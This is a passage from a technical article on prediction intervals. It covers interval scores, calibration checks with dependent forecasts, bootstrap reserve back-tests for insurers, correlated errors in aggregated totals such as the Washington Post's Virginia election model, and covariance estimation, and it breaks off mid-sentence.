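Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each patient beyond a limit adds 20 points. If 450 patients join the 20-site trial, the Poisson plug-in interval, 367 to 433, scores 66 + 20 × 17 = 406. The corrected interval, 343 to 457, contains the outcome, so its score is its width, 114. If 410 patients had joined, both intervals would have contained the outcome, and the Poisson interval would have had the better score, 66 compared with 114. Over many such trials, the Poisson interval's penalties outweigh the benefit of its narrower width, and it averages about 193, compared with about 143 for the corrected interval.

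The score is proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected result by reporting the quantiles they believe in. The weighted interval score combines K intervals with the median m:

WIS = [ ½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ ] / (K + ½)

where ISₖ is the interval score of interval k. If the corrected forecast also includes a 50% interval from 377 to 423, an outcome of 450 gives (25 + 0.25 × 154 + 0.05 × 114)/2.5, or 27.7 patients. A bare forecast of 400 would score its absolute error, 50. Apart from a factor of two, the weighted score equals the average pinball loss over the quantiles.

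Bracher and colleagues recommend splitting the score into interval width, penalties for forecasts that were too low and penalties for forecasts that were too high. They also suggest averaging the score separately for each horizon. Errors in a cumulative count build up over time, so the longest horizon can dominate an average taken across all horizons. For one period ahead, scoring the new events gives the same result as scoring the running total, because adding the known past count shifts the interval and the outcome equally.

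Gneiting and colleagues' rule of maximising sharpness subject to calibration still applies, and an average score can't replace it. Bracher and colleagues compared two models of flu-like illness whose intervals were about equally sharp. The first model's 80% intervals covered 88% of outcomes, and the second's covered 100%. The second model forecast better, with an average score of 0.25 against 0.35 (lower is better), but its intervals were plainly too wide.

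When two forecasts both miss badly, the choice of score can also determine which one ranks higher. Bracher and colleagues compared two forecasts for an outcome of 190, one with mean 60 and a long tail, the other with mean 80 and a shorter tail. The second has the better (lower) weighted interval score, 88.9 against 105.3 (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022, *Correction*). But the first has the better logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the exact outcome. The second was probably more useful to someone ordering hospital beds, because its mean was closer to 190.

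### What fifty forecasts can show

If n forecasts are independent and the true coverage is 90%, the standard error of the empirical coverage is

√(0.9 × 0.1/n)

This is 4.2 percentage points for 50 forecasts and 3 points for 100. Getting it down to 1 point takes 900.

With 50 forecasts, a perfectly calibrated 90% interval will show coverage of 84% or less about one time in eight. Real faults are also hard to detect. Suppose the company with 50 past trials rejects any method with nine or more misses, which a true 90% interval would reach about 6% of the time. The Poisson-gamma plug-in interval, whose true coverage is 82%, would still pass 44% of the time. Fifty trials are enough to expose the Poisson interval, which has 66% coverage, but not to reliably distinguish a good interval from a mediocre one.

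Histograms divide the same outcomes into even smaller groups. With 50 outcomes and ten bars, calibrated forecasts would produce about five outcomes per bar, give or take two, so moderately uneven bars are not evidence of miscalibration. Gneiting and colleagues consider a plot of the cumulative percentiles adequate for small samples and reserve histograms of 10 or 20 bars for large ones.

### Forecasts that miss together

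These calculations are too optimistic for most real back-tests, because the forecasts are rarely independent. If a forecaster predicts the next 200 days every ten days, neighbouring forecasts share 190 days, and one unusual month can make a dozen of them miss. Even with ideal forecasts made k steps ahead, the percentiles where the outcomes fall can be dependent up to k − 1 steps apart. A year of weekly forecasts for the next four weeks contains only 13 that don't overlap.

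Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, ask whether 85% coverage from a nominal 90% interval reflects miscalibration or chance. They estimate the standard error by dividing part of the record into consecutive blocks and measuring how much coverage varies between them. Suppose 100 weekly forecasts fall into five blocks of 20, with coverage of 100, 100, 95, 95 and 60%. Average coverage is 90%, and the variation between blocks implies a standard error of 6.8 points, compared with 3 if the forecasts were independent. The 100 forecasts therefore give about as much information about coverage as 20 independent ones. Five blocks give only a rough estimate of the standard error, so Zhai and colleagues use a wider margin based on Student's t distribution. If the dependence between forecasts fades very slowly with time, even the normal approximation can fail.

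Units create the same problem when one shock hits them all. If the misses of n units have a correlation of ρ with one another, they carry as much information about coverage as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent units. With 50 units and a correlation of 0.2, that is fewer than five.

Flu forecasts for US hospitals show how strongly misses can cluster in the same weeks. In *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024) scored an ensemble of many teams' forecasts for 52 states and territories. Over the 2022–23 season, its 95% intervals covered 81% of the weekly counts. If the 52 places had missed independently at that rate, coverage in a single week would seldom have been more than 11 points from 81%. Instead, it ranged from 29% to 100% for forecasts one week ahead and fell as low as 15% for forecasts four weeks ahead.

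### Turning points

The one-week forecasts had their worst week in late November 2022, when admissions were climbing towards their early December peak. The intervals held in the quiet months but failed when hospitals most needed them, and the seasonal average coverage of 81% does not show how badly.

McDonald and colleagues saw a related pattern in COVID-19 case forecasts, whose medians tended to be too low while cases were rising and too high while they were falling. Pooled over a whole wave, these opposite biases can produce a U-shaped histogram. The forecaster may then widen every interval, including those for quiet weeks, when the actual problem is that the forecasts respond too slowly to change.

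One remedy is to report coverage separately for rising, flat and falling periods, grouping forecasts by something known on the forecast date, such as whether counts had risen over the previous two weeks. If the forecaster groups them by what happened afterwards, even a perfect method will seem to predict too low in the weeks when counts rose, because those weeks include the unexpected increases.

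Even then, the evidence is limited. The 2022–23 flu season had one national peak, so about 30 weeks of forecasts for 52 places tested the ensemble on little more than one turning point.

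## Widening intervals that prove too narrow

Insurance provides a longer test than one or two flu seasons. An insurer has to set aside a reserve for accidents that have happened but that it hasn't finished paying for. The payments add up over about ten years to a total of money instead of events. US insurers report their payments to regulators every year on a standard form, so researchers can take an old report, forecast the remaining payments from it and look up what the company later paid.

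### The over-dispersed Poisson bootstrap

Actuaries often use the over-dispersed Poisson bootstrap to put a range around the reserve. The usual reference is England and Verrall (2002), *Stochastic Claims Reserving in General Insurance*. The method builds on the chain ladder, a simple projection. The insurer arranges its payments in a triangle, with a row for each accident year and a column for each year of payments. The oldest row is complete and the newest has a single entry.

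*Stochastic Loss Reserving Using Bayesian MCMC Models* (Meyers, 2019) includes the triangle of a commercial car insurer that had paid $1.4 million by the end of 1997 on that year's accidents. For earlier accident years, total payments had grown to 1.87 times their first-year level on average by the end of the second year and about 3.3 times by the end of the tenth. The chain ladder therefore put the final cost of the 1997 accidents at about $4.6 million, but it turned out to be $4.1 million.

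The bootstrap turns this single number into a distribution:

1. Work backwards from the latest totals, using the average growth factors, to find the payment m that the chain ladder implies for each past entry in the triangle.
2. Compare it with the actual payment C by computing the residual (C − m)/√m.
3. Estimate the dispersion parameter φ by adding up the squared residuals and dividing by the number of payments minus the number of fitted parameters. A ten-year triangle has 55 payments and 19 parameters, so the divisor is 36.
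4. Enlarge every residual by √(55/36), because a model with 19 parameters fits its own 55 payments more closely than it will fit new ones.
5. Draw residuals at random, with replacement, and use them to build an artificial triangle with entries m + r√m, where r is the residual drawn.
6. Apply the chain ladder to the artificial triangle to project the future payments.
7. Draw each future payment from a gamma distribution with the projected mean and a variance of φ times that mean.
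8. Add up the future payments, repeat the last four steps 10,000 times and read off the quantiles.

The method takes its name from the quasi-Poisson model, whose variance assumption it uses. Its intervals are not plug-in intervals, because the growth factors change from one artificial triangle to the next.

### Insurers that miss together

Leong, Wang and Chen, in *Back-Testing the ODP Bootstrap of the Paid Chain-Ladder Model*, tested the method on the records of large US insurance groups. For homeowners' insurance, they used each group's payments up to the end of 2000 to simulate what it still owed on that year's accidents, then found the percentile at which the actual payments fell. Actual payments exceeded the 90th percentile for 46 of the 75 groups, compared with the seven or eight expected from calibrated forecasts.

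The same test for 1996 gave the opposite result, with 45 of 76 groups paying less than their 10th percentile. A researcher who tested only one of these years would have concluded that the method was badly biased upward or downward, depending on the year.

Across the 1,038 cases from accident years 1989 to 2002, about 20% of the outcomes were above the 90th percentile and 30% were below the 10th, so a range meant to contain 80% of outcomes contained about half. Most other lines of insurance also had too many outcomes at both extremes, though for medical liability and private cars the forecasts were mainly too high. Leong and colleagues tried a few simple fixes. Using 20 accident years of data instead of ten made the distributions wider for some companies and narrower for others. For workers' compensation, they replaced payments with incurred losses, which also include claims adjusters' estimates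 for open claims, but the ranges were still too narrow.

Because insurers' errors are correlated, the effective sample size is closer to 14 than to 1,038. The years aren't independent either, because the industry tends to reserve too much for several years and then too little for several more, a pattern known as the reserving cycle. Shapland (2019), in *Back-Testing the ODP Bootstrap & Mack Bootstrap Models*, tested eight models on a much larger database of 30,707 sets of triangles from 16 lines of insurance, and all eight gave ranges that were too narrow. But the forecasts started in only nine different years, so the test confirms the finding for many more companies but adds little evidence about the cycle.

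### What resampling leaves out

Part of the failure comes from the method itself. A UK working party ran the bootstrap on simulated claims that met all its assumptions, and Leong and colleagues report that between 1% and 4% of the outcomes exceeded the 99th percentile. That fault matters to anyone who relies on the far tail, but it can't explain why 46 of 75 insurers ended up above the 90th percentile.

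The larger problem is that the residuals contain mostly independent noise. Suppose inflation raised the cost of every repair in one past year. The chain ladder estimates a level for each accident year and a growth factor for each year of payment, and these estimates absorb much of the rise. An Australian actuarial report quoted by Leong and colleagues says a well-fitting model will "fit away most past systemic episodes of risk".

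Resampling then breaks up most of the pattern that remains in the residuals. If all the payments made in the inflationary year were still above their fitted values, the bootstrap would scatter those positive residuals across the artificial triangle, where they would mix with negative ones and largely cancel. It also draws each future payment separately. Hardly any of the 10,000 simulated futures would therefore contain a run of years in which everything cost more, the kind of future that makes 46 insurers miss at once.

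Meyers found that a shared influence can go undetected until the outcomes are known. He compared models with correlated and independent errors on 119 pairs of insurance lines, each pair sold by one company. On the data available in 1997, independent errors fitted better for all 119 pairs. On the later payments, correlated errors fitted better for 75 pairs under one model and 73 under another. Meyers looked for the cause but could conclude only that unknown variables had affected the later payments. The majorities are modest, but they are a reason not to take independence in the fitted data as evidence of independence in the future.

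### Repairing the model first

A back-test can fail for reasons other than shared shocks. The model may also fail to capture a pattern in the data, in which case it is better to use a better model than to widen the interval. Meyers explored this idea with 200 triangles from 1997, 50 from each of four lines of insurance, and compared each forecast with what the company had paid up to nine years later.

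Meyers measured calibration with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap, in percentage points, between the cumulative distribution of the percentiles at which the outcomes fell and the straight line that calibrated forecasts would produce. With 200 independent outcomes, a gap above 9.6 points would arise by chance only one time in 20. The table includes Mack's model, which uses a formula to derive a standard error for the chain ladder.

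| Model | Data | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Over-dispersed Poisson bootstrap | Payments | 24.1 |
| Mack | Payments | 23.1 |
| Mack | Incurred losses | 15.4 |
| Changing settlement rate | Payments | 3.1 |
| Correlated accident years | Incurred losses | 10.8 |
| Combined model | Payments | 8.7 |
| Combined model | Incurred losses | 9.4 |

The bootstrap failed on payments mainly because its forecasts were too high. Many insurers had begun to settle claims faster, so early payments made up a larger share of the final cost, but the chain ladder still multiplied them by the old growth factors. When Meyers added a parameter for the change in settlement speed, the gap fell to 3.1.

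The extra parameter did not help every insurer. For the car insurer described above, it lowered the total forecast for all ten accident years from $40.1 million to $37.6 million, and the actual total was $40.0 million.

On incurred losses, Mack's forecasts were too narrow, which is the more familiar fault. Meyers widened them by letting each accident year's error depend on the previous year's. This reduced the gap to 10.8, but the forecasts still narrowly failed the test. A model that combined both kinds of data passed the test on each.

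Better models can therefore fix part of the failure, but the evidence comes from a single starting year. Leong and colleagues found that forecasts for homeowners' insurance were also too high in 1996, so some of what looks like faster settlement may be one phase of the reserving cycle. Meyers chose companies with fairly steady business and asks for tests on other periods. Almost all the models also failed the Anderson-Darling test, which gives more weight to the extreme percentiles, close to where the limits of a 90% interval lie.

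### How much width a shared error needs

If errors are still larger than expected after the forecaster has corrected what the model can explain, the intervals need to be wider. How much wider depends on whether the units share the excess error.

In the 20-site trial, the corrected interval of 400 ± 57 is based on a variance of 1,200. Suppose each site's future rate also differs from its past rate by a random error with a standard deviation of 10%, for reasons not visible in the first 100 days of data. The expected count at each site is 20 patients, so the error has a standard deviation of 2 patients and a variance of 4. If the errors are independent across the 20 sites, they add 80 to the total variance, and the interval widens only to ± 59.

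If a rival trial or a new treatment guideline changes the count at every site by the same percentage, the resulting error in the total has a standard deviation of 40 patients. This adds 1,600 to the variance, bringing it to 2,800, and widens the 90% interval to 400 ± 87. If the forecaster leaves this error out and keeps ± 57, the nominal 90% interval covers about 72% of outcomes.

### A larger dispersion parameter

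The simplest remedy is to multiply the variance by a larger dispersion parameter, which works well when the problem is extra noise in the individual counts. In *The Negative Binomial Chain-Ladder* (2026), nominal 95% intervals for outstanding claims based on a Poisson variance covered 13–55% of outcomes. The over-dispersed Poisson bootstrap covered 82–88%, and a negative binomial model came 4 to 13 points closer to 95%, with somewhat wider intervals where overdispersion was strong.

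A shared error is harder to capture this way because it barely affects the individual counts. At each of the 20 sites, the shared 10% error raises the variance of the forecast error only from 60 to 64. Estimating the dispersion parameter from single sites would therefore give about 1.07, however many sites there were. Applied to the total, this gives an interval of ± 59, when it should be ± 87.

The forecaster could instead estimate the dispersion parameter from the totals of past trials. If those trials were the same size as this one, the estimate would be 2,800/1,200, or 2.33, and the interval would have the right width. The same estimate would make the interval too narrow for a larger trial, because a dispersion parameter makes the variance grow in proportion to the expected total, while the variance from a shared error grows with the square of that total.

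### Stretching the quantile multiplier

Bootstrap calibration replaces the usual multiplier of 1.645 with two found by simulation, one for each limit. Menssen and colleagues fit a model to the historical counts and use it to generate 10,000 artificial histories, each with a new count to predict. They refit the model to every history and compute the limits. For a 95% interval, they adjust the lower multiplier until 97.5% of the new counts are at or above their lower limits, then adjust the upper multiplier the same way.

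In their simulations, uncalibrated intervals for overdispersed counts fell short of 95% coverage when there were fewer than 20 historical groups. Calibrated intervals came close to 95% with only five groups, but were slightly too wide when the counts had no overdispersion. Calibration also corrects for skewness. For 66 control groups from the Ames test, with an average of 25 colonies, it moved the interval from 7.4–42.7 to 9.7–45.2. The width hardly changed, but both limits rose because the distribution has a long right tail.

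The method needs enough data to fit the underlying model. In some simulated settings with many zeros and ten or fewer patients, the fitting routine for the negative binomial failed on more than half of the data sets, but the quasi-Poisson model did not have this problem. *Prediction intervals for overdispersed multinomial data with application to historical controls* (Budig, Schaarschmidt and Menssen, 2026) extended calibration to counts that fall into several categories. Coverage was usually close to 95%, but could drop to about 75% with ten categories and only five or ten small historical groups.

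Calibration cannot account for influences missing from the simulated histories. Menssen and colleagues assume that the past and future counts come from the same process, an assumption they call strong but necessary. If the forecaster simulated histories of the 20-site trial from the Poisson-gamma model, the calibrated multiplier should be close to the 2.015 from Mountain and Sherlock's formula. The interval would again be ± 57, which allows for error in the estimated rate but not for a rival trial. To account for such events, the historical groups have to be whole past trials, each with its own good or bad luck.

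### A shared random multiplier

Leong and colleagues modelled the shared influence directly. For each insurer and year, they divided the actual payments by the mean of the bootstrap forecast and fitted a gamma distribution to these ratios. For homeowners' insurance, the fitted distribution had a mean of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 19%. They then drew one total from the bootstrap and one factor from the gamma distribution, multiplied them, and repeated this 10,000 times.

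In the 20-site trial, a factor with a standard deviation of 19% would add 5,776 to the variance and widen the interval from ± 57 to about ± 137.

A forecaster who copies this recipe may count the independent noise twice. The ratio of actual to expected payments varies partly because of shared influences and partly because of each company's own luck, which the bootstrap already simulates. If past trials like the example had a total error variance of 2,800, the ratios would have a standard deviation of 13%. Using the full 13% for the shared factor would raise the variance to about 4,000 and widen the interval to ± 104. Subtracting the 1,200 that the model already explains leaves a variance of 1,600 for the shared factor, or a standard deviation of 10%, which gives the correct interval of ± 87.

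The shared multiplier's advantage is clearest when the size of the forecast changes. In the table, settings that suit the 20-site trial are applied to a trial with 200 similar sites and 4,000 expected patients. The sites share a 10% error in both trials.

| Nominal 90% interval | 20 sites: half-width | Coverage | 200 sites: half-width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further widening | 57 | 72% | 180 | 34% |
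| Dispersion parameter from single sites (1.07) | 59 | 73% | 186 | 35% |
| Dispersion parameter from past totals (2.33) | 87 | 90% | 275 | 49% |
| Shared multiplier (10%) | 87 | 90% | 682 | 90% |

Raising the quantile multiplier from 1.645 to 2.51 would give the same results as the dispersion parameter of 2.33. Either is adequate when the past and future totals are about the same size. A forecaster who must apply one setting to both small and large totals needs the shared multiplier.

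### A spread learned from few errors

All three remedies estimate the extra width from past errors, and usually few of those are independent. Suppose a forecaster has 14 past periods, as Leong and colleagues had, and estimates the standard deviation of the shared factor at 10%. Even if the periods were independent and the factor normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation would run from about 7% to 16%. The half-width for the 20-site trial could then reasonably be anything from 74 to 120. In a reserving cycle, errors in neighboring years are correlated, so 14 years provide less information than 14 independent periods would.

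Leong and colleagues accept that their gamma distribution could differ in another period. They chose a span with one rise and one fall of the cycle to avoid favouring either. The percentiles were spread evenly after the adjustment, but the ratios used to make it came from the same back-test. The result therefore shows that a gamma factor can describe those years, but not how well it would do in later ones. A fairer test would fit the factor on early periods and check coverage on later ones. Conformal correction follows the same principle by setting the interval ends from errors on data not used to fit the model.

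### A biased centre

Widening an interval can also hide a forecast that is wrong on average. *What Paid Triangles Identify about Reserve Uncertainty* (2026) compared chain-ladder forecasts with actual payments for 452 insurance portfolios. The median portfolio paid 0.70 of its forecast, 78% paid less than forecast, and all the portfolios together paid 0.85 of the total forecast. Selection may explain some of this shortfall, because the comparison included only portfolios with a forecast above $100,000, which favours forecasts that were too high.

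Suppose the forecast for the 20-site trial had the same bias, so that trials with a forecast of 400 recruited 340 patients on average. The interval of 400 ± 57 would cover about 46% of outcomes. Widening it to ± 104 would restore 90% coverage, but the interval would run from 296 to 504, and very few outcomes would fall in its upper half. Moving the centre to 340 would also give 90% coverage, with the interval still at ± 57.

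Correcting the centre is harder when the bias changes direction. In a second remedy, Leong and colleagues shifted the forecasts for each accident year by the amount that made the percentiles as even as possible. Shapland objects that this works only in hindsight, because an actuary today would have to guess the current phase of the cycle to know which way to shift. Shapland also argues that Leong and colleagues blame outside shocks for some errors that come from weaknesses in the bootstrap itself. For example, the chain ladder scales up the first year's payments, so an unusually high first payment makes both the forecast and its simulated variance too large.

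Shapland would use the large database as a benchmark for the interval's width and leave actuaries to correct its centre by judgment. This separates the two problems, but it depends on the actuaries getting the centre right.

### The cost of extra width

An interval can also become too wide to use. *Conditional Prediction for Macro-Level Claims Reserving* (2026) studies a bootstrap that provably cannot understate the uncertainty for one common model of claims. In one setting its intervals covered 95.6% of outcomes, but their width was 357 times the true reserve. The excess width was greatest for the most recent accident years, where insurers have the fewest payments to estimate from and most need a usable range.

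The interval score, for which lower is better, penalizes both leaving out a real shared error and allowing for one that doesn't exist. If the 20 sites share a 10% error, the ± 87 interval scores about 218 on average and the ± 57 interval scores 266. If there is no shared error, ± 57 scores 143 and ± 87 scores 177. Leaving out a real 10% error therefore adds 48 points to the score, and allowing for one that doesn't exist adds 34. With little evidence either way, a moderate allowance is the safer choice. This doesn't hold for a large allowance. If there is no shared error, the ± 137 implied by the homeowners' factor scores about 274, nearly twice as much as the interval without it.

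## Adding up units that move together

A shared multiplier moves every unit by the same percentage. Most real units are less closely linked. Neighbouring counties, for example, may rise and fall together while distant ones hardly affect each other. The correlation between two units' forecast errors measures how closely the errors move together, with 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors in a fixed proportion. When many units are added up, ignoring a correlation too small to notice in any one pair can still make the total's interval far too narrow.

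### The variance of a sum

Suppose a total has n units, and the forecast error of each has variance s². The variance of the total is the sum of the n variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of different units. There are n(n − 1) such pairs, and if any two units have a correlation of ρ, each pair adds ρs². This gives

variance of the total = ns² + n(n − 1)ρs² = ns²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If the units were independent, the variance would be ns². Assuming independence therefore understates the variance by the factor in brackets, the same factor that reduced the effective number of forecasts in a back-test.

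With 100 units and a correlation of 0.05, the variance of the total is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95 times what it would be if the units were independent, so the standard deviation is 2.4 times as large. A nominal 90% interval that assumes independence extends only 0.67 true standard deviations each way and covers about 50% of outcomes. One unit's error would explain only 0.25% of the variance in another's, but the effect on the total is large because its variance includes 9,900 covariance terms and only 100 variances.

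The table gives the coverage of a nominal 90% interval when the forecaster wrongly assumes independence.

| Units | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 83% | 67% |
| 50 | 82% | 62% | 38% |
| 100 | 76% | 50% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 38% | 18% | 9% |

The same formula applies to the 20-site trial with a shared 10% error. Each site's forecast error has a variance of 64, of which 4 is shared, so the correlation is 4/64 = 0.0625. The factor is 2.19, and 20 × 64 × 2.19 gives the variance of 2,800 found earlier. Adding similar sites would never bring the standard deviation below 10% of the expected total, whereas if the errors were independent, that percentage would keep shrinking towards zero.

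Correlation between units matters less when one unit makes up most of the total. Fosdick and Raftery (2012), in *Regional Probabilistic Fertility Forecasting by Modeling Between-Country Correlations*, forecast births per woman for world regions as population-weighted averages of countries. Once fertility has fallen in every country, the correlations in their model triple the variance for Eastern Africa, where the largest of 15 countries has 22% of the women. They increase the variance by only 10% for Northern America, where one country has 90% of the women.

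### Good intervals for units, poor ones for the total

Forecasts for separate units can perform well while the forecast for their total fails, as happened with Japanese disease counts. *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* (November 2026) forecasts weekly cases in each of Japan's 47 prefectures. For syphilis, its 50% intervals for single prefectures covered 78% of the counts, and its 95% intervals covered 98%. Most of the excess coverage arises because the counts are small whole numbers.

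The national total is too large for rounding to matter. Its one-week-ahead 95% intervals, calculated by treating the prefectures as independent given the past, contained the observed total in fewer than 95% of the 677 weeks from 2012 to 2024 for each of the four diseases.

| Disease | All weeks | Holiday weeks | Other weeks | Average correlation | All weeks, after widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
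| Syphilis | 83% | 41% | 87% | 0.024 | 92% |
| Enterohemorrhagic E. coli | 86% | 71% | 87% | 0.018 | 96% |
| Legionellosis | 81% | 84% | 80% | 0.029 | 93% |
| Amebiasis | 92% | 75% | 94% | 0.009 | 95% |

Holidays cause part of the problem. In the 63 weeks that included New Year, Golden Week or Obon holidays, reporting fell in every prefecture at once, and the syphilis count was below the interval in 56% of those weeks. Forecasters know these dates in advance, so they can add them to the model and move the centre of the forecast instead of widening every interval.

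The rest comes from low correlations that are easy to overlook. Correlations of 0.009 to 0.029 among 47 prefectures multiply the variance of the national total by 1.4 to 2.3. Outside holiday weeks, the actual variance of the national errors was 1.3 to 3.2 times what the model implied, and the ratio was highest for legionellosis. The formula for this multiplier is only a rough guide here because it assumes all prefectures are equally variable, but Tokyo had 26% of syphilis cases in 2022 to 2024.

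The last column shows the effect of a simple correction, which widens each week's interval according to the size of the national errors in earlier weeks. The intervals became 1.2 to 1.5 times as wide, and coverage rose to between 92% and 96%. This is a fair test of the correction because it uses only earlier errors, although the forecasts used final counts rather than those available at the time.

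In a simulation from the same study, ten sites each follow the model exactly, but the correlation between their counts in the same period varies. Intervals for single sites covered 97% of counts at every level of correlation. The nominal 95% interval for the total contained it 95% of the time with no correlation, 61% with a correlation of 0.5 and 49% with 0.9. The formula above predicts 60% and 48% for the two correlated cases.

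The problem is worse where units share strong daily shocks. For taxi passengers travelling between regions of Manhattan in 2019, the errors of the 78 flows had an average correlation of 0.28. The 95% intervals for single flows covered 95.2% of the counts, but the interval for the daily total covered only 61%. In *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting and Operations through Probabilistic Forecast Aggregation* (2025), 90% intervals for the combined output of many solar sites never covered more than 30% at any time of day when the sites were treated as independent. These intervals were about a tenth as wide as those that allowed for correlation.

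Analysts often forecast sales store by store too. According to *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting* (2020), treating the stores as independent "massively understates" the uncertainty in the total. Correlation between stores doesn't change any single store's distribution, so checking stores one at a time won't reveal the problem, and the forecaster has to back-test the total.

### The Washington Post's Virginia model

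The obvious remedy is to estimate how every pair of units moves together. The Washington Post tried this in its first live election model, for the 2019 elections to Virginia's House of Delegates and state Senate. The model forecast the number of votes cast in each of about 2,000 precincts and used these forecasts to predict totals for districts and the state (Bronner, Johri and Bowers, 2020, *Predicting Elections using Live Data at The Washington Post*).

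Before the polls closed, a linear regression predicted each precinct's turnout from earlier elections, primaries and the age and ethnicity of its residents. As precincts reported, the model updated the forecast for the others. If μ₁ is the forecast for the precincts still to report, μ₂ the forecast for those that have reported and a their actual turnout, the new forecast is

μ₁ + Σ₁₂Σ₂₂⁻¹(a − μ₂)

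and its covariance matrix is

Σ₁₁ − Σ₁₂Σ₂₂⁻¹Σ₂₁

Here Σ₂₂ contains the variances and covariances of the reported precincts, Σ₁₁ those of the outstanding precincts, and Σ₁₂ and Σ₂₁ the covariances between the two groups. Unexpectedly high turnout in one precinct raises the forecast for the precincts correlated with it, and each report narrows the remaining uncertainty.

Suppose that in a smaller trial with 20 sites, ten report their final counts first, with 220 patients enrolled instead of the expected 200. With the shared 10% error, the variance of that subtotal is 1,000 and its covariance with the subtotal for the other ten sites is 400. The forecast for those other sites rises by 20 × 400/1,000 = 8 patients, to 208, and its variance falls from 1,000 to 840. If the sites were independent, neither the forecast nor its variance would change.

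The full covariance matrix for 2,000 precincts has about two million distinct entries, and Bronner and colleagues had at most four comparable elections to estimate them from. The estimated matrix was numerically unstable. Its updated covariances jumped to zero after very few precincts had reported, and it could have produced impossible negative variances for district totals.

They tried two standard repairs, a prior distribution for the matrix and an adjustment by a multiple of the identity matrix. Neither helped enough, so they replaced the two million entries with simpler rules. For the Senate, they used a single variance for all precincts, one covariance for precincts in the same district and another for precincts in different districts. For the House, they made the covariance a linear function of the physical distance between two precincts and the difference in their demographics. This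 function had only three coefficients, but it still didn't guarantee a valid matrix.

The Post aimed for 95% coverage. The table shows what the precinct intervals achieved during the night, with their average width in votes.

| Precincts reporting | House: coverage | House: width | Senate: coverage | Senate: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 1,107 | 90% | 644 |
| 25% | 98% | 843 | 90% | 485 |
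| 50% | 90% | 383 | 86% | 261 |
| 75% | 86% | 128 | 81% | 93 |
| Last count (House 87%, Senate 92%) | 95% | 25 | 91% | 0.15 |

Bronner and colleagues offer two explanations for the dip. The first is that rural precincts tend to report early and urban ones late. Democrats, who cluster in cities, did well that night, so turnout was probably high in the places least represented in the early results. The second is that the intervals may have shrunk too fast, because it was unclear how to adjust the statistical distribution behind them as precincts reported. Halfway through the count, the House intervals were 35% as wide as at the start, whereas Bronner and colleagues would have expected them to be about half as wide.

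The recovery in coverage at the end is weak evidence that the intervals improved, because the coverage figures probably include precincts that had already reported. At the last Senate count, the forecasts for outstanding precincts were off by 151 votes on average, so intervals 0.15 votes wide can't have contained 91% of those results. If every precinct that had already reported counted as a hit, the 81% coverage at three-quarters reporting would mean that only about a quarter of the outstanding Senate precincts fell inside their intervals.

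Statewide turnout gives the clearest evidence of shared error. The first House forecast was 1.92 million votes, about 220,000 too low. Forecasts for single precincts were off by 148 votes on average. With 2,000 independent errors of that size, the statewide total would typically have been off by only about 8,000 votes.

The House model generally did better than the Senate model, which Bronner and colleagues attribute to its covariance rule. That is plausible, but the Senate also had fewer past elections under the same districts, and we can't separate the two causes with results from one night. By the 2020 general election, the Post had switched to quantile regression.

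### Computing is cheap and history is scarce

Once a forecaster has a covariance matrix, drawing correlated normal errors from it takes little time. *High-dimensional Gaussian sampling* (2020) describes the Cholesky factorisation as the most common way to do this. The factorisation finds a triangular matrix L that gives the covariance matrix when multiplied by its own transpose. Multiplying L by a list of independent standard normal numbers then produces one set of errors with the right correlations.

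The factorisation takes about n³/3 operations. *Elliptical slice sampling* (2010) points out that a program can store the result, so that each later draw takes only on the order of n² operations. For 2,000 precincts, the factorisation takes about 2.7 billion operations and each draw about 4 million, so 10,000 simulated elections add about 40 billion. An ordinary laptop can do this in seconds. The computing demands become serious with 100,000 units, such as every product in every store, where the matrix alone fills 80 gigabytes.

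A forecaster who wants only an interval for a normally distributed total can calculate it without simulation, because the variance of the total is the sum of all the entries in the units' covariance matrix.

Estimating the matrix is usually the harder limit because it requires data from past periods, which more computing power can't provide. Four elections provide at most four independent patterns of error across the precincts, and the sample covariance matrix allows only mixtures of those patterns. Once four precincts have reported, the updating formula will usually treat the other 1,996 as known exactly, which would explain why the Post's covariances collapsed to zero. The updating formula needs the inverse of the sample covariance matrix, but that matrix has no inverse when there are more units than observations, a general problem that *Spectrum Estimation* (2014) describes.

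Even with more history, the correlation between two units is hard to measure. Suppose a forecaster has 20 past periods for 100 units, and the true correlation between each pair is 0.05. The standard error of the estimate for one pair is about 0.23, more than four times the true value, and there are 4,950 pairs. If the forecaster assumes that all pairs have the same correlation and estimates it from the variance of the past totals, the standard error is about 0.02, which is still large but small enough for the estimate to be usable.

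The two approaches are similar because the entries of the sample covariance matrix add up to exactly the sample variance of the past totals. For the statewide total, the two million entries in the Post's matrix therefore held no more information than four past errors in statewide turnout. Even if errors are independent and normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval based on four observations puts the true standard deviation between 0.6 and 3.7 times the estimate. The full matrix is useful only for other questions, such as the total for one district or an update after some precincts have reported.

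Shrinkage is the standard way to stabilise the matrix. *Covariance Estimation* (2012) describes Ledoit and Wolf's version, which takes a weighted average of the sample matrix and the identity matrix. The sample matrix is right on average but erratic. Averaging it with the identity matrix makes the estimate more stable, though the identity matrix may itself be far from the true covariance matrix. *Covariance matrix estimation in the singular case using regularized Cholesky factor* (2025) gives a newer method.

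The identity matrix has no correlations, so shrinking towards it lowers the estimated correlations and narrows the interval for a total. If the forecaster gives it half the weight, a correlation of 0.05 becomes 0.025, and the nominal 90% interval for the total of 100 units covers the actual total 79% of the time. Shrinking instead towards a matrix in which every pair has the average correlation makes the individual correlations less noisy and keeps their sum the same.

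A back-test repeats both jobs at every forecast date. For 2,000 units and 200 dates, factorising and drawing would take about nine trillion operations, which would take minutes. But the shortage of data gets worse, because the forecaster may use only the periods before each date. Testing on the last of the Post's four elections would leave three for estimating the matrix, and testing on the second would leave one.

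### Structures with fewer numbers

Since the data can support only a few numbers, the forecaster has to choose which ones. The simplest structure gives every pair the same correlation. To simulate it, draw one shared standard normal number W for the whole period and one number eᵢ for each unit, and set

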